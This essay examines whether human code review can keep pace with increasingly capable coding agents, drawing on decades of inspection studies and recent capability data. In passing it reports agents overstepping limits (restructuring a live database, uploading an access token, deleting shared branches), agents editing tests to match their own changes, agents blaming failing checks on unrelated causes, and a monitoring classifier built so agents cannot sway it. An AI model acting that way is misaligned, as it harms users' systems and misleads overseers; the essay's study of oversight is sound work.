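# Human review of coding agents' work as the agents become more capable

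## What it means to review a coding agent's work

A coding agent is an AI model that carries out a software task by itself. Someone describes what they want, and the agent reads files, runs commands, edits code and tries out the result over many steps before it hands back finished work. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Software teams have long had a second programmer read new code before it goes into use, which is called code review. Teams that use agents generally expect a person to review an agent's work in the same way.

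Review of human-written code worked partly by luck. *Agentic Code Review* (2026), an essay by an open-source developer, points out that a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, so review kept pace without anyone planning for it. Agents write code far faster than people can read it. Whether review can still work depends partly on what counts as reviewing the code.

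### From a request to a merged change

Suppose a theatre sells tickets on its website and some customers complain that the site charged them twice. An engineer asks a coding agent to find the cause and fix it. The agent searches the code and finds that a customer who presses "pay" again because the page is slow sends a second payment request.

Before editing any code, the agent can write a plan for a person to check. It might propose to grey out the button after one press. An engineer who knows the system would object that a phone with poor signal sometimes resends a request on its own, which a grey button doesn't prevent. It would be better for the theatre's server to recognise and ignore repeated requests. Correcting the plan takes a minute or so, since no code exists yet. Some people now put most of their effort into planning. *Agentic Code Review* describes Kun Chen, a developer working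 alone, who writes detailed plans and lets 20 to 30 agents work from them for hours. Chen has largely stopped reading the resulting code and relies on an automated check before it is merged.

Once the engineer has agreed to the plan, the agent carries it out in single steps, called actions, such as editing a file or running a command, which is a typed instruction that the computer carries out at once. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code by default asks for the user's approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. This request is called a permission prompt. Most prompts in the theatre's case would be dull, but one might matter a great deal, such as a request to run a command that empties the payments database. That command is harmless if the agent has connected to a practice copy and ruinous if it has connected to the real one. Anthropic keeps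 a log of real incidents of roughly this kind. In one, an agent tried to restructure a live database. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token for GitHub, the site where many teams keep their code, to an internal computing cluster. Some commands can't be undone, so it is a great advantage that the prompt comes before the command runs.

The agent finishes by submitting a change, which is a set of edits to be accepted together. GitHub calls this a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff. The theatre's change might add forty lines across three files, and the reviewer would see the new lines marked against the old ones. It would probably include a test, a small program that runs the code and checks the result against what should happen. This test would send the same payment twice and check that there is only one charge. Tests run automatically, and many teams refuse any change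 that fails one. Passing a test shows only that the code handles the cases the test's writer thought of, and that writer is often the agent itself. *Agentic Code Review* advises people to read edits to tests more carefully than the code itself, since an agent may change how a program behaves and then change the test to match.

If the reviewer is satisfied, someone merges the change into the shared code that everyone else builds on, and it eventually reaches customers. If a merged change causes trouble, the team can revert it, which restores the old version. Suppose the agent's fix treats any two payments from one card within a minute as a repeat, so a customer who buys tickets for two different shows pays for only one of them. The team reverts the change, and the double charges return until someone writes a better fix. The theatre still has to sort out every payment that went wrong before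 the revert.

Checking at one of these points is a poor substitute for checking at another. A command that empties a database doesn't appear in the edits, so a careful reader of the finished change would miss it. Someone who approves forty commands one by one may never notice that together they produce the wrong fix.

### What makes a review meaningful

Review is meaningful when the reviewer has time to examine the change, can understand it, and would stop it if it were bad. A recorded approval doesn't show that these conditions were met, and any one of them can fail while the other two hold.

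A reviewer can know the code well and have the authority to reject changes, but lack the time to review them properly. For example, an engineer might come back from lunch to six finished changes of several hundred lines each, with a release due at three o'clock, and spend only ninety seconds on each change.

One of Anthropic's logged incidents illustrates how a reviewer's understanding can fail. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a parallel version of the code that someone is working on). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete all those whose names matched a pattern it had written. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A reviewer who saw that command in a permission prompt, and couldn't work out which branches the pattern covered, might study it for ten minutes and still be no better able to decide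 whether to approve it.

A reviewer may also lack the power to stop a bad change. Claude Code has a setting that turns off every permission prompt. An expert who uses it can still read and understand each command as it runs, but the agent no longer waits for an answer. Pressure has a similar effect on reviewers who do have the formal power to stop a change, as when a junior engineer sees a flaw but approves the change anyway because the manager has promised the feature to a client.

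Outsiders can't easily tell from records whether these conditions held. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and it describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Such fatigue is plausible, but the percentage is weak evidence for it, because perfectly careful users would also accept 93% of prompts if 93% of the actions were harmless. The share of dangerous actions that people approve would be more useful, but it can't be calculated from the acceptance rate alone.

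### Legible actions and legible reasoning

Whether a reviewer understands a piece of work depends on the work as well as the reviewer. Legibility is how easily a competent person can tell from an action or a change what it does and whether it is right. Engineers already judge code partly by something similar. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* counts code as good if it works and if another engineer can understand it and build on it. The theatre's fix might meet only the first standard, passing every test but being so tangled that nobody can tell what it would do with a refund.

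Agents also write out reasoning as they work, and a separate line of safety research examines whether that text reveals what an agent is really trying to do. The subject here is how easily a reviewer can understand the agent's actions. Anthropic's "auto mode" for Claude Code shows that actions can be judged without the reasoning. In this mode, a second AI model, a classifier, allows or blocks the riskier actions in place of the user. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and also removes the output of the agent's tools. When its engineers left both in, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases in which agents had overstepped. Anthropic regards monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning as complementary, because a forbidden command can expose an agent that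 hides its reasons, and written reasons can expose an agent whose commands look harmless.

According to *Agentic Code Review*, an agent's reasoning usually disappears once the change exists, so the reviewer has to work out from the code alone what the agent was trying to achieve.

### How long the tasks have become

The standard measure of task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR rates each task by how long a human expert needs to complete it, then fits a curve that gives an agent's chance of success at each length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses the term "50% time horizon" for the length at which that chance is one half. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long agents work; they typically take a fraction of the human time on the tasks they complete.

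Anthropic notes that in March 2024 its best model could handle software tasks that take people about four minutes. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the figure for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Most of the human completion times behind the new figure are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which reanalysed METR's earlier method, found the doubling time reliable but the time horizons (the task lengths models can handle) less so. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a forty-hour horizon anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

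In one case from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of AI training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

Agents do less well on everyday work than on METR's tasks, which have mostly been self-contained, with results that a program can score. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents completed delegated research tasks without human intervention. In October 2026, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%, though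 researchers also changed what they delegated between then and October. Success varies widely with the kind of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

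*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026), reports the widest gap. At a success rate of 80%, it finds that benchmark trends imply task lengths 33 times those OpenAI sees internally and 41 times those Google sees. Naam inferred the benchmark figures from a different index of model ability, so the exact ratios deserve some caution, but the direction fits the other evidence. For a reviewer, this means that agents now return work on the scale of days, and someone has to identify the large share of it that is wrong or incomplete.

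### Three ways for work to outgrow review

Agents can produce more changes than reviewers have time to read, even if each change is short and clear. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. At Anthropic, the typical engineer now merges eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Running time and lines of code both overstate useful output, but a reviewer has to read the useless lines too. *Agentic Code Review* cites a finding by Faros AI that merges no one had reviewed rose by 31.3% as teams went from low to high use of AI. Faros AI sells tools to software teams, so it has an interest in the result.

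A single change can also be too large to review well, even if no part of it is difficult. By the last file of a 3,000-line change, the reviewer may have forgotten what the early files did. In the same Faros data, the average size of a change grew by 51%. Hiring more reviewers would shorten a long queue but would do little for one very large change, which the agent would have to split into parts that make sense on their own.

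Other changes are too hard to understand, even if they are tiny. Ten lines of encryption code may be right or wrong for reasons that only a specialist could follow. Sometimes the difficulty is less technical, and the reviewer mainly lacks the intent behind the code. *Agentic Code Review* quotes a developer who felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". When a person wrote the change, at least one human had understood it before the reviewer saw it. Adding reviewers or splitting the change into smaller pieces helps only if some reviewer has the knowledge needed to understand it.

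Evidence on review often addresses only one of these problems. A count of unread merges measures the number of changes but doesn't show whether a reader would have understood them. Studies of how many defects people find at different reading speeds cover time and size. Experiments in which people judge short pieces of work beyond their expertise test difficulty but not workload. A company that halves the size of its changes may therefore find that its reviewers catch more slips but are no better able to judge the encryption code.

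## What code inspection studies found about speed, size and defects

Software engineers were measuring how well people find mistakes by reading code long before coding agents existed. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described inspection, a formal procedure in which several colleagues study a piece of code separately and then go through it together in a meeting. *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005) lists Fagan's rules for inspections. The ideal team has four inspectors. Each should prepare at about 100 lines of code an hour and never faster than 200. The meeting should cover about 125 lines an hour and never more than 250, and everyone should stop after two hours.

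Most teams now review code more informally, with one or two colleagues reading a change on screen when they have time. But advice about how much code to read at once, how fast and for how long still draws on inspection studies. If the numbers are right, there is a limit to how much of an agent's work a person can properly check. The studies all concern code that people wrote, and they vary a good deal in quality.

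### Three ways to score a review

The review rate is the number of lines read per hour. An engineer who spends 90 minutes reading a 300-line change to the theatre's ticketing code has a review rate of 200 lines an hour.

The engineer finds six defects in the 300 lines reviewed. Over the next few months, tests and customer complaints reveal four more, so the change contained at least ten. Yield is the share of the defects present that the review found, which here is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. Found-defect density is the number of defects found per thousand lines reviewed, which is 6 ÷ 300 × 1,000, or 20.

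A team mostly wants to know the yield, because it shows how many defects get past the reviewer. But the team can calculate it only after someone finds the missed defects in another way, and the calculation leaves out any that nobody ever finds. If the theatre's change had two more defects that nobody found, the true yield was 50%.

Density is much easier to get, since a team can calculate it as soon as the review ends, but it is also much easier to misread. A density of 20 defects per thousand lines could come from a review that found all six defects in a 300-line change, or from one that found only six of thirty.

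### Programmers reviewing their own exercises

Some of the best evidence for reading slowly comes from a training course called the Personal Software Process, in which engineers write a series of small programs and log their time and every defect they find. In the later exercises, they read through each program before compiling it (translating it into a form the computer can run). Compiling and testing then expose much of what the reading missed, so the logs can be used to estimate the yield, which is the share of defects that the reading caught.

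Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of these logs, covering 371 and 246 programs. They used regression to estimate how yield changes with review rate, allowing for other factors such as the programmer's ability, and mixed models to account for similarities between programs by the same person. Review rate still mattered after these adjustments. Programmers who read at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in their code, and nearly two-thirds of those in their designs.

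Paulk's earlier dissertation, which used different sets of logs from the same course, gives a better idea of how much slow reading helps. Programmers who read no more than 200 lines an hour found 52–55% of the defects in their code, and those who read faster found 42–44%. A gain of about ten percentage points would be useful, but individual results varied so much that whether a review was slow or fast explained only about 2% of the variation in the share of defects found. Paulk also found no speed at which that share dropped sharply. The analysis used 200 lines an hour because that was already the recommended limit.

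Reviews may also be slow partly because the reviewer found defects. Vallespir and Nichols (2016) explain in *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* that the course counts all the time a programmer spends in the review phase, including repairs. A programmer who reads 200 lines in 40 minutes and finds nothing has a review rate of 300 lines an hour. If the same reading had turned up five defects that took four minutes each to fix, the logged time would be an hour and the rate would be 200. Slow reviews would then look more effective even if speed made no difference, and adjusting for the programmer's ability doesn't remove this problem.

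Reviewing one's own small program also differs from reviewing somebody else's large one. The programmer wrote the code recently and knows what each line is for, while a person reviewing an agent's change has to work that out. But programmers tend to see what they meant to write, and Vallespir and Nichols advise taking a break of between an hour and a day before starting the review. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

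The course provides very little evidence about large changes. Its designers meant each exercise to fit into an afternoon, so nobody had to keep thousands of lines in mind. Paulk found that program size had no significant effect on yield, but the sizes in the course hardly varied, so this result doesn't rule out an effect in larger programs.

The defects on the course were probably easier to find than the ones that matter in an agent's change. Programmers read their code before compiling or testing it, when it still contained typing mistakes that a computer would catch in seconds. In a later set of logs, Vallespir and Nichols found that programmers caught 62% of their coding mistakes at this stage. A coding agent can usually compile and test its work before handing it over, so the human reviewer is left with the defects that those checks missed. I expect reviewers to catch a smaller share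 of these.

### Inspections by teams in industry

The evidence for slow reading is weaker outside the classroom. Paulk also had records of 162 code inspections from a project that maintained a high-reliability system. Inspections below 250 lines an hour found 61% of the defects present, while faster ones found 72%. The gap could be due to chance, but the standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of the slower inspections to about 24 points in favour of the faster ones. A benefit from slow reading as large as the one in the training course is therefore unlikely on this project.

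Paulk suggests that the project had so many other quality controls that a hurried inspection did little harm. That could explain why customers reported almost no problems, but it doesn't explain why hurried inspections found as large a share of the defects as slow ones. Perhaps the teams went faster when the code was easy. The same dissertation covers a smaller project with five programmers and 15 modules. In that project, slower reviews tended to find a larger share of the defects when programmers reviewed their own designs and code and when the team inspected designs. The link was not significant when the team inspected code.

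*Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) tested NASA's inspection rules against a much larger set of records, from 2,529 inspections across 81 projects. The inspections covered requirements, designs and test plans as well as code, so NASA measured speed in pages per hour of meeting. Before 1995, inspections that kept to the recommended page rate found an average of 15.6 defects, and the others found 7.4. From 1995 onwards, the averages were nearly the same, at 4.4 and 4.1. However, only 23 of the later inspections kept to the recommended rate, so a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

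An earlier version of the NASA analysis did find a benefit in the later period, but the benefit disappeared when the researchers corrected a recording error. Some NASA centres had entered a meeting's total person-hours as its length. The older result has a different weakness. People at an inspection meeting have to discuss each defect they find, so a document with many defects slows the meeting down, much as repairs do in the training course.

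Shull and Seaman found that, across all years combined, slower inspections that kept within the recommended page rate turned up more defects per page but fewer per hour of work. A team with one important change to check might gladly accept that tradeoff, but it is harder to accept for a team with a queue of agents' changes, where an extra hour on one change may mean that nobody reads another.

### The Cisco study

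The limits that software teams quote today come largely from a single study by SmartBear, a company that sells code review tools. SmartBear's own summary, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, published by AgileConnection, describes 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code over ten months, ending in May 2006. Fifty Cisco developers working on MeetingPlace, an audio and video conferencing product, reviewed every change before it entered the shared code. They used SmartBear's Code Collaborator, which showed the old and new code side by side and recorded how long people spent. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, SmartBear's founder, Jason Cohen, emphasised that this was production code and that the reviews involved no meetings or printouts. In those respects, the study is closer to current practice than Fagan's inspections are.

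The developers' own defect logs were unreliable, so SmartBear read the discussions from 300 randomly chosen reviews. It defined a defect as any code change that would not have happened without the review. According to *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blogger's critical reading of the full study, 61% of these reviews found no defects. The average was 32 defects per thousand lines.

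SmartBear compared how many defects reviewers found per line of code. The rate fell sharply when a change was longer than 200 lines, so SmartBear recommends keeping changes to about 200 lines, and to 400 at most. Reviewers who read more slowly than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average, while those who read faster than 450 were below average in 87% of cases. SmartBear therefore advises reading fewer than 500 lines an hour, and preferably fewer than 300.

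SmartBear also advises reviewers to stop after 60 minutes, or 90 at most, saying that detection falls off steeply after that. The argument in AgileConnection mostly derives a one-hour limit from two other limits, 400 lines at once and 400 lines an hour. The one-hour limit doesn't follow from these, because someone who reads 200 lines at 100 lines an hour obeys both and takes two hours. SmartBear adds that concentration generally fades after 60 to 90 minutes, which is plausible but is a general claim about people, not a finding from Cisco.

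### Why density can mislead

The study's main weakness is that nobody knew how many defects the changes contained. SmartBear therefore measured how effective a review was by its defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines of code. A reviewer who finds five defects in every review scores 50 on a 100-line change and 5 on a 1,000-line change, even if their skill is the same.

That reviewer did a worse job on the large change only if it contained more defects than the short one. If each change contained six defects, the reviewer found five of the six both times, a yield of 83%. If defects were instead spread evenly through the code, so that the short change contained six and the long one sixty, the reviewer found 83% of the defects in the short change and only 8% in the long one. The density figures are identical in both cases, so they can't show which is true.

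The fall in defect density at Cisco probably has two causes. More code generally means more mistakes, so reviewers likely missed some defects in the larger changes. But large changes also often contain moved or renamed files, or the same small edit repeated in dozens of places, which adds many lines and few defects. The Cisco reviews averaged 1,280 lines, more than three times SmartBear's maximum, though a few enormous changes may account for much of that.

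The speed limit has the same flaw, because review speed and defect density are both calculated from the number of lines. If the reviewer in the example spends half an hour on each change, they review the short one at 200 lines an hour and the long one at 2,000. A chart of density against speed would make the faster review look ten times worse, even though both reviews took the same time and found the same number of defects.

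*Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* concludes that reviewers found defects at a roughly constant hourly rate, whatever the size of the change. If that is right, and reviewers did not spend proportionally more time on large changes, they would have found fewer defects per line in those changes. They could then find more by spending longer on large changes, and splitting the changes up would help mainly by making reviewers spend that time. The evidence for a constant rate is thin, though. It rests partly on the fact that 94% of reviews found fewer than 20 defects an hour, which is weak support because most reviews found none.

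Guides that repeat these numbers seldom mention the doubts. Atlassian's *Code review best practices* and SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review* both give the limit of 200 to 400 lines as general advice. One SmartBear page describes defect density as "almost zero after 400" lines, but density tends toward zero whenever changes grow and the number of defects found does not. A SmartBear white paper promises a yield of 70–90% to teams that follow its limits. Density alone can't support that figure, because yield also depends on how many defects the reviewers missed.

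### Notes from the author

In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had written notes for the reviewer beforehand, explaining how the change worked or why it was written that way. Reviewers found very few defects in these changes, never more than 30 per thousand lines and most often none.

AgileConnection gives two opposite explanations. Authors have to reread their code to write the notes, so they may fix their own mistakes before anyone else looks. Or the notes may make reviewers complacent, so that they check only that the code does what the notes describe. In the theatre's case, a note might explain that the code ignores a second payment from the same card within a minute. The reviewer could confirm that it does and never think of a customer buying tickets for two different shows.

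SmartBear read a sample of reviews that included notes from the code's author and concluded that the notes helped, because reviewers often argued with them and commented on other parts of the code. *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* leans toward the view that notes make reviewers less critical, citing the blogger's own experience that code is harder to disagree with when its author is explaining it. The blogger also wanted to know how often reviewers found defects in the lines that had notes, which SmartBear doesn't report.

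Even that figure wouldn't settle the question, since a low number would fit either explanation. The number of defects found after the changes were merged would be more useful. If changes with notes had fewer of these defects, the programmers had probably cleaned up their code, although careful programmers may also be more likely to write notes.

This matters more now that agents can explain every change fluently with almost no effort. The optimistic explanation depends on authors catching their own mistakes as they write, and the Cisco data can't show whether agents do. The pessimistic explanation requires only that the reviewer trust what the author wrote. Anthropic's automated classifier can't be swayed by the agent's commentary because it never sees it, but a person who reads the agent's description before the code can be.

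### A randomised experiment at Lucent

In the studies above, people chose their own speed and worked on whatever changes came up. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, assigned the conditions of each review at random. They studied a Lucent Technologies project to write a compiler for the software of a telephone switching system. The project held 88 inspections over 18 months, each covering about 300 lines of code on average.

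For each piece of code, the researchers randomly chose the number of reviewers per team (one, two or four) and the number of teams (one or two). When there were two teams, they also randomly chose whether the code's author had to fix the first team's findings before the second team began. They picked the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

The researchers didn't know how many defects each piece contained either, so they tried to estimate the total with a method that biologists use to count fish. When two reviewers work separately, the less their lists of defects overlap, the more defects probably remain. The lists often had nothing in common, so the method failed and the researchers used the density of found defects instead. Density is much safer to use here than at Cisco because the researchers assigned code to each arrangement at random. Differences in the code's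 length and quality were therefore due to chance, and a consistent difference in density would suggest that one arrangement really caught more defects.

Neither team size nor the number of sessions had a statistically significant effect on defect detection. Teams of four found no more defects than teams of two, and two teams of two found no more than one team of four. Making code authors fix defects between two sessions didn't reliably help. With two-person teams, it roughly doubled the time before an inspection was complete, though only four inspections tested this.

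A single reviewer did worse than two. This result comes from only seven inspections, because the researchers stopped using single reviewers early to protect the product. Timing probably doesn't explain the result, since inspections generally found more defects in the first months of the project than later.

Teams of four found no more defects than teams of two, which is odd because their members' lists overlapped so little. While preparing, members of the larger teams found as many defects each as members of the smaller ones. Porter and colleagues suspect that something went wrong in the meetings, where larger teams dismissed more of the problems that individuals had raised, some of which may have been real.

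Who reviewed the code seems to have mattered much more than how many people did. *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a set of slides on the Lucent experiment and later work, attributes about 2% of the variation in defects found to how the inspection was organised and about 50% to differences in the code and the reviewers. It describes reviewer expertise as the best explanation so far of why some inspections find more defects than others.

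How people read also affects how many defects they find. The same slides describe experiments in which students and professionals looked for defects in written software requirements. Those who followed a step-by-step procedure for finding one type of defect found more defects of that type than people with a checklist or no method, and just as many of the others. The checklist was no better than having no method. Requirements aren't code, but the result suggests that someone reviewing the theatre's change might do better to trace what happens to a repeated payment than to work from a checklist that lists "payments" as an item.

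### What reviewers find

A review can be worthwhile even if it finds no bugs. At Lucent, programmers classified each problem that inspections raised in their code after trying to fix it. They classified 18% as true defects, where the code had to be changed because it broke the requirements or design, or ran inefficiently. Another 60% led to changes that only made the code easier to read or brought it into line with coding standards. The remaining 22% were false alarms that needed no change.

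In the theatre's case, a true defect would be the rule that treats two purchases as one. A reviewer might also ask the author to rename a variable from "x2" to "seats_left", which changes nothing for customers but helps the next engineer. A false alarm might be a complaint that the code never checks for an expired card, when another file already does.

Comparing these studies is risky because they counted defects differently, so the same review could have found many defects by one study's count and none by another's. SmartBear counted any change that a review prompted, which would include renaming a variable. Porter and colleagues left such changes out when they compared review arrangements, because some reviewers always reported style problems and others never did. The training course counted mistakes that a compiler would have caught.

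The 60% matters because code can pass every test and still be so tangled that the next person to change it, whether by hand or by supervising an agent, may break something. Some of the 60% was disagreement about style, and the Lucent researchers suggested leaving more of that to automated tools. But a company that judges review only by the bugs it catches will overlook much of review's effect on the code.

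### Which limits deserve trust

The advice to read slowly has reasonable support, mainly from the training course, where researchers could measure yield, and also from NASA's older records. The main reasons for caution are that slower teams did no better in some industrial inspections and that finding defects may itself slow a review down. A rate of 200 lines an hour is a sensible planning target, but not a sharp cutoff.

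The limit of 500 lines an hour is a rule of thumb, because the comparison behind it makes large changes look bad almost automatically. Very high speeds are still suspect, because at 1,000 lines an hour a reviewer has only 3.6 seconds for each line. That may be enough for a list of ticket prices, but not for the logic that decides whether to charge a customer.

The limit of 200 to 400 lines per review is a rule of thumb as well. It may still be good advice, because a short change is easier to keep in mind. None of these studies tested the limit fairly. In a fair test, researchers would plant known defects in a 1,000-line change, then give some reviewers the whole change and others the same code in five parts, with the same total time for everyone.

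The one-hour limit has the weakest support of the three Cisco rules. A test did not support NASA's similar rule that meetings should last less than two hours. Inspectors found an average of 23.6 defects in longer meetings and 7.1 in shorter ones. The longer meetings may well have covered more material, so this result is not a reason to review for longer. People do get tired, but these studies don't establish when a code reviewer should stop.

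Having two reviewers instead of one has the best experimental support, although the evidence comes from a handful of inspections at one company. The same experiment does not support adding a third or fourth. A second reviewer doubles the total reviewing time, which is harder to manage as agents produce more and larger changes. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 15 hours to read a 3,000-line change, and two would need 30 hours in total.

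## Why better agents could be harder or easier to review

The inspection studies could treat programmers' ability as roughly fixed. Coding agents improve every few months, and each improvement changes how much code reviewers receive, how many mistakes it contains and how visible those mistakes are. Only some of these changes help the reviewer.

### What changes as agents improve

An agent that can take on longer tasks will usually hand back larger changes. A long investigation can end in a one-line fix, but a task that would take a person a week, such as adding season tickets to the theatre's website, generally touches a lot of code. There will also be more changes to review, because when a small improvement costs a few dollars instead of a day's wages, the theatre will ask for improvements it used to skip. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that human review capacity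 doesn't grow to match, so the bottleneck gets worse with every gain in productivity.

The mistakes that remain may also be harder to see. According to *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), newer models in a family generally produce fewer bugs, but faulty logic becomes more prominent as simpler slips disappear. The survey's evidence runs only to about GPT-4o, an old model. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) compares two later models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sonnet 4 passed more of the programming tasks (77% against 72%), but 14% of its bugs were in the most severe category, up from 7% for the older model. That share can rise just because minor bugs become rarer. If Sonnet 4 made half as many bugs in total, it made about as many severe ones as the older model.

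Clearer evidence that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot comes from outside programming. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 AI models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's answers. One of the larger models rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from a weak model, but only 17% of those from a much stronger one. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easier to detect. Strong models might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the wrong solution looked coherent. The judges were models and none of the tasks involved code, but a person could have the same trouble reviewing a well-organised code change built on one bad assumption.

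Even so, fewer mistakes may get through overall. At those rates, the judge misses 32 of every 100 wrong solutions from the weak model and 83 of every 100 from the strong one. If the strong model produces less than about two-fifths as many wrong solutions as the weak one, the judge will still miss fewer in total.

Better agents might also produce work that is easier to check. Clear names and a simple structure would help a reviewer find more defects at the same reading speed. Good tests could cover cases that the reviewer would otherwise have to work through by hand, and a good explanation could show where the agent was unsure. But faster work isn't necessarily easier to check. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites a field study of the coding tool Cursor that found faster work in the short term and more complex code in the long term. A fluent explanation could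 also make reviewers complacent, which was a concern about authors' notes at Cisco.

Agents' own tests and explanations are still unreliable. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested agents on features that evolve over several stages. Agents stopped when their own tests passed, but passing those tests only weakly predicted whether the code would pass the benchmark's hidden tests. In 367 stages the agent finished with a check still failing, and in 321 of those it said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before. Some of those statements may have been true, but a reviewer would have to investigate.

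### Counting the defects that get through

A simple formula shows how these effects combine:

**escaped defects = lines of code × defect density × (1 − yield)**

Defect density here means the number of defects per line, including those nobody finds. Yield is the share of defects that review catches, and it tends to fall as people read faster.

Suppose a team merges 5,000 lines of code a month and spends 25 hours reading them, or 200 lines an hour. If the code has 20 defects per thousand lines and reviewers find 55% of them, they catch 55 of the 100 defects and miss 45.

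Now suppose agents triple the amount of code and reviewers have no more time to read it. They have to read 600 lines an hour, and their yield falls to an assumed 20%. The table shows the results at three defect densities. All the inputs are assumptions chosen to show how the formula works.

| | Lines | Defects per 1,000 lines | Defects present | Yield | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
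| Before agents | 5,000 | 20 | 100 | 55% | 55 | 45 |
| Triple the code, same density | 15,000 | 20 | 300 | 20% | 60 | 240 |
| Density that keeps escapes level | 15,000 | 3.75 | 56 | 20% | 11 | 45 |
| Density falls further | 15,000 | 2 | 30 | 20% | 6 | 24 |

If defect density stays the same, the number of defects reviewers catch rises slightly, while the number they miss rises more than fivefold. A manager who counted only the defects reviewers report would not see that increase. To keep missed defects at 45, density has to fall to 3.75 defects per thousand lines, less than a fifth of its original level.

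The 20% yield is the least certain input. In the training course, programmers who read faster than 200 lines an hour still found 42–44% of their defects. At a yield of 43%, the density would still have to fall by nearly three-quarters, to about 5.3. But many of the defects in the course were easy slips that an agent would now fix itself, so the yield on agents' work is quite possibly lower.

In the last row of the table, customers get three times as much new code with about half as many escaped defects, while reviewers stop six defects a month, down from 55. The software has improved but review has become much less useful, so a team needs to assess each separately. A drop in customer complaints is good evidence that the software is better, but very weak evidence of whether anyone would catch a bad change.

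This matters most in a month when the agent produces more defects than usual, perhaps because the team has given it unfamiliar work. If defect density jumped from 2 to 10, the code would contain 150 defects, and reviewers with a 20% yield would miss 120 of them, compared with about 68 at the old 55% yield.

The formula also counts a misspelt label and a bug that charges a customer twice as one defect each. If agents eliminate minor defects like misspellings first, defect density will fall much faster than the harm from the defects that reviewers miss.

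### The claim that checking is easier than producing

People often check work they couldn't have done themselves. If that is generally possible, reviewers might keep up with agents that program much better than they do. Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, made this argument in 2022 in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, calling it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. For example, it is much easier to compare two smartphones than to build a better one. Wei gives a software example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but checking whether it works is quick.

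Leike's most detailed example is academic peer review. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while four reviewers might spend a total of 12 hours on it. When two committees judged the same papers, they made the same decision on 77% of them. This shows that reviewers can learn something real about a paper from a short review, but not that the committees were right, since both can miss the same flaw. They would also often agree by chance, because the conference rejects most papers.

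*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested the principle by having AI models solve hard mathematics problems and then judge each step of their own solutions. The models judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had solved correctly, which the paper presents as a hopeful sign. But this is a low bar, because a model that approved every step without reading it would be right about all the correct steps and wrong about all the others, making the two shares equal.

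Leike also gives exceptions, such as nutritional supplements. Buyers can't tell without a laboratory whether the pills contain what the label promises, and the market is full of poor products. Some qualities of software are similarly hard to check. A visitor to the theatre's website can see that it sells tickets, but not whether it stores card numbers safely. Leike leaves open whether code is easier to judge than to write when the reviewer can't run it, perhaps because it might contain something malicious. Rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

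John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, rejects the general principle in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Wentworth thinks the principle seems true because people have in mind problems whose answers are easy to check, such as equations and passwords. Wentworth's counterexample is a program that eventually stops running. Such a program can be a single line long, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

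Code reviewers don't have to judge every possible program, though. As one commenter on Wentworth's post points out, a reviewer who can't tell whether a program will stop can ask for one where the answer is obvious. Another commenter notes that most websites make users write comments in a much simpler format than HTML, the code behind web pages, because it is hard to confirm that a piece of HTML is harmless. A software team could likewise refuse any change that its reviewers can't follow.

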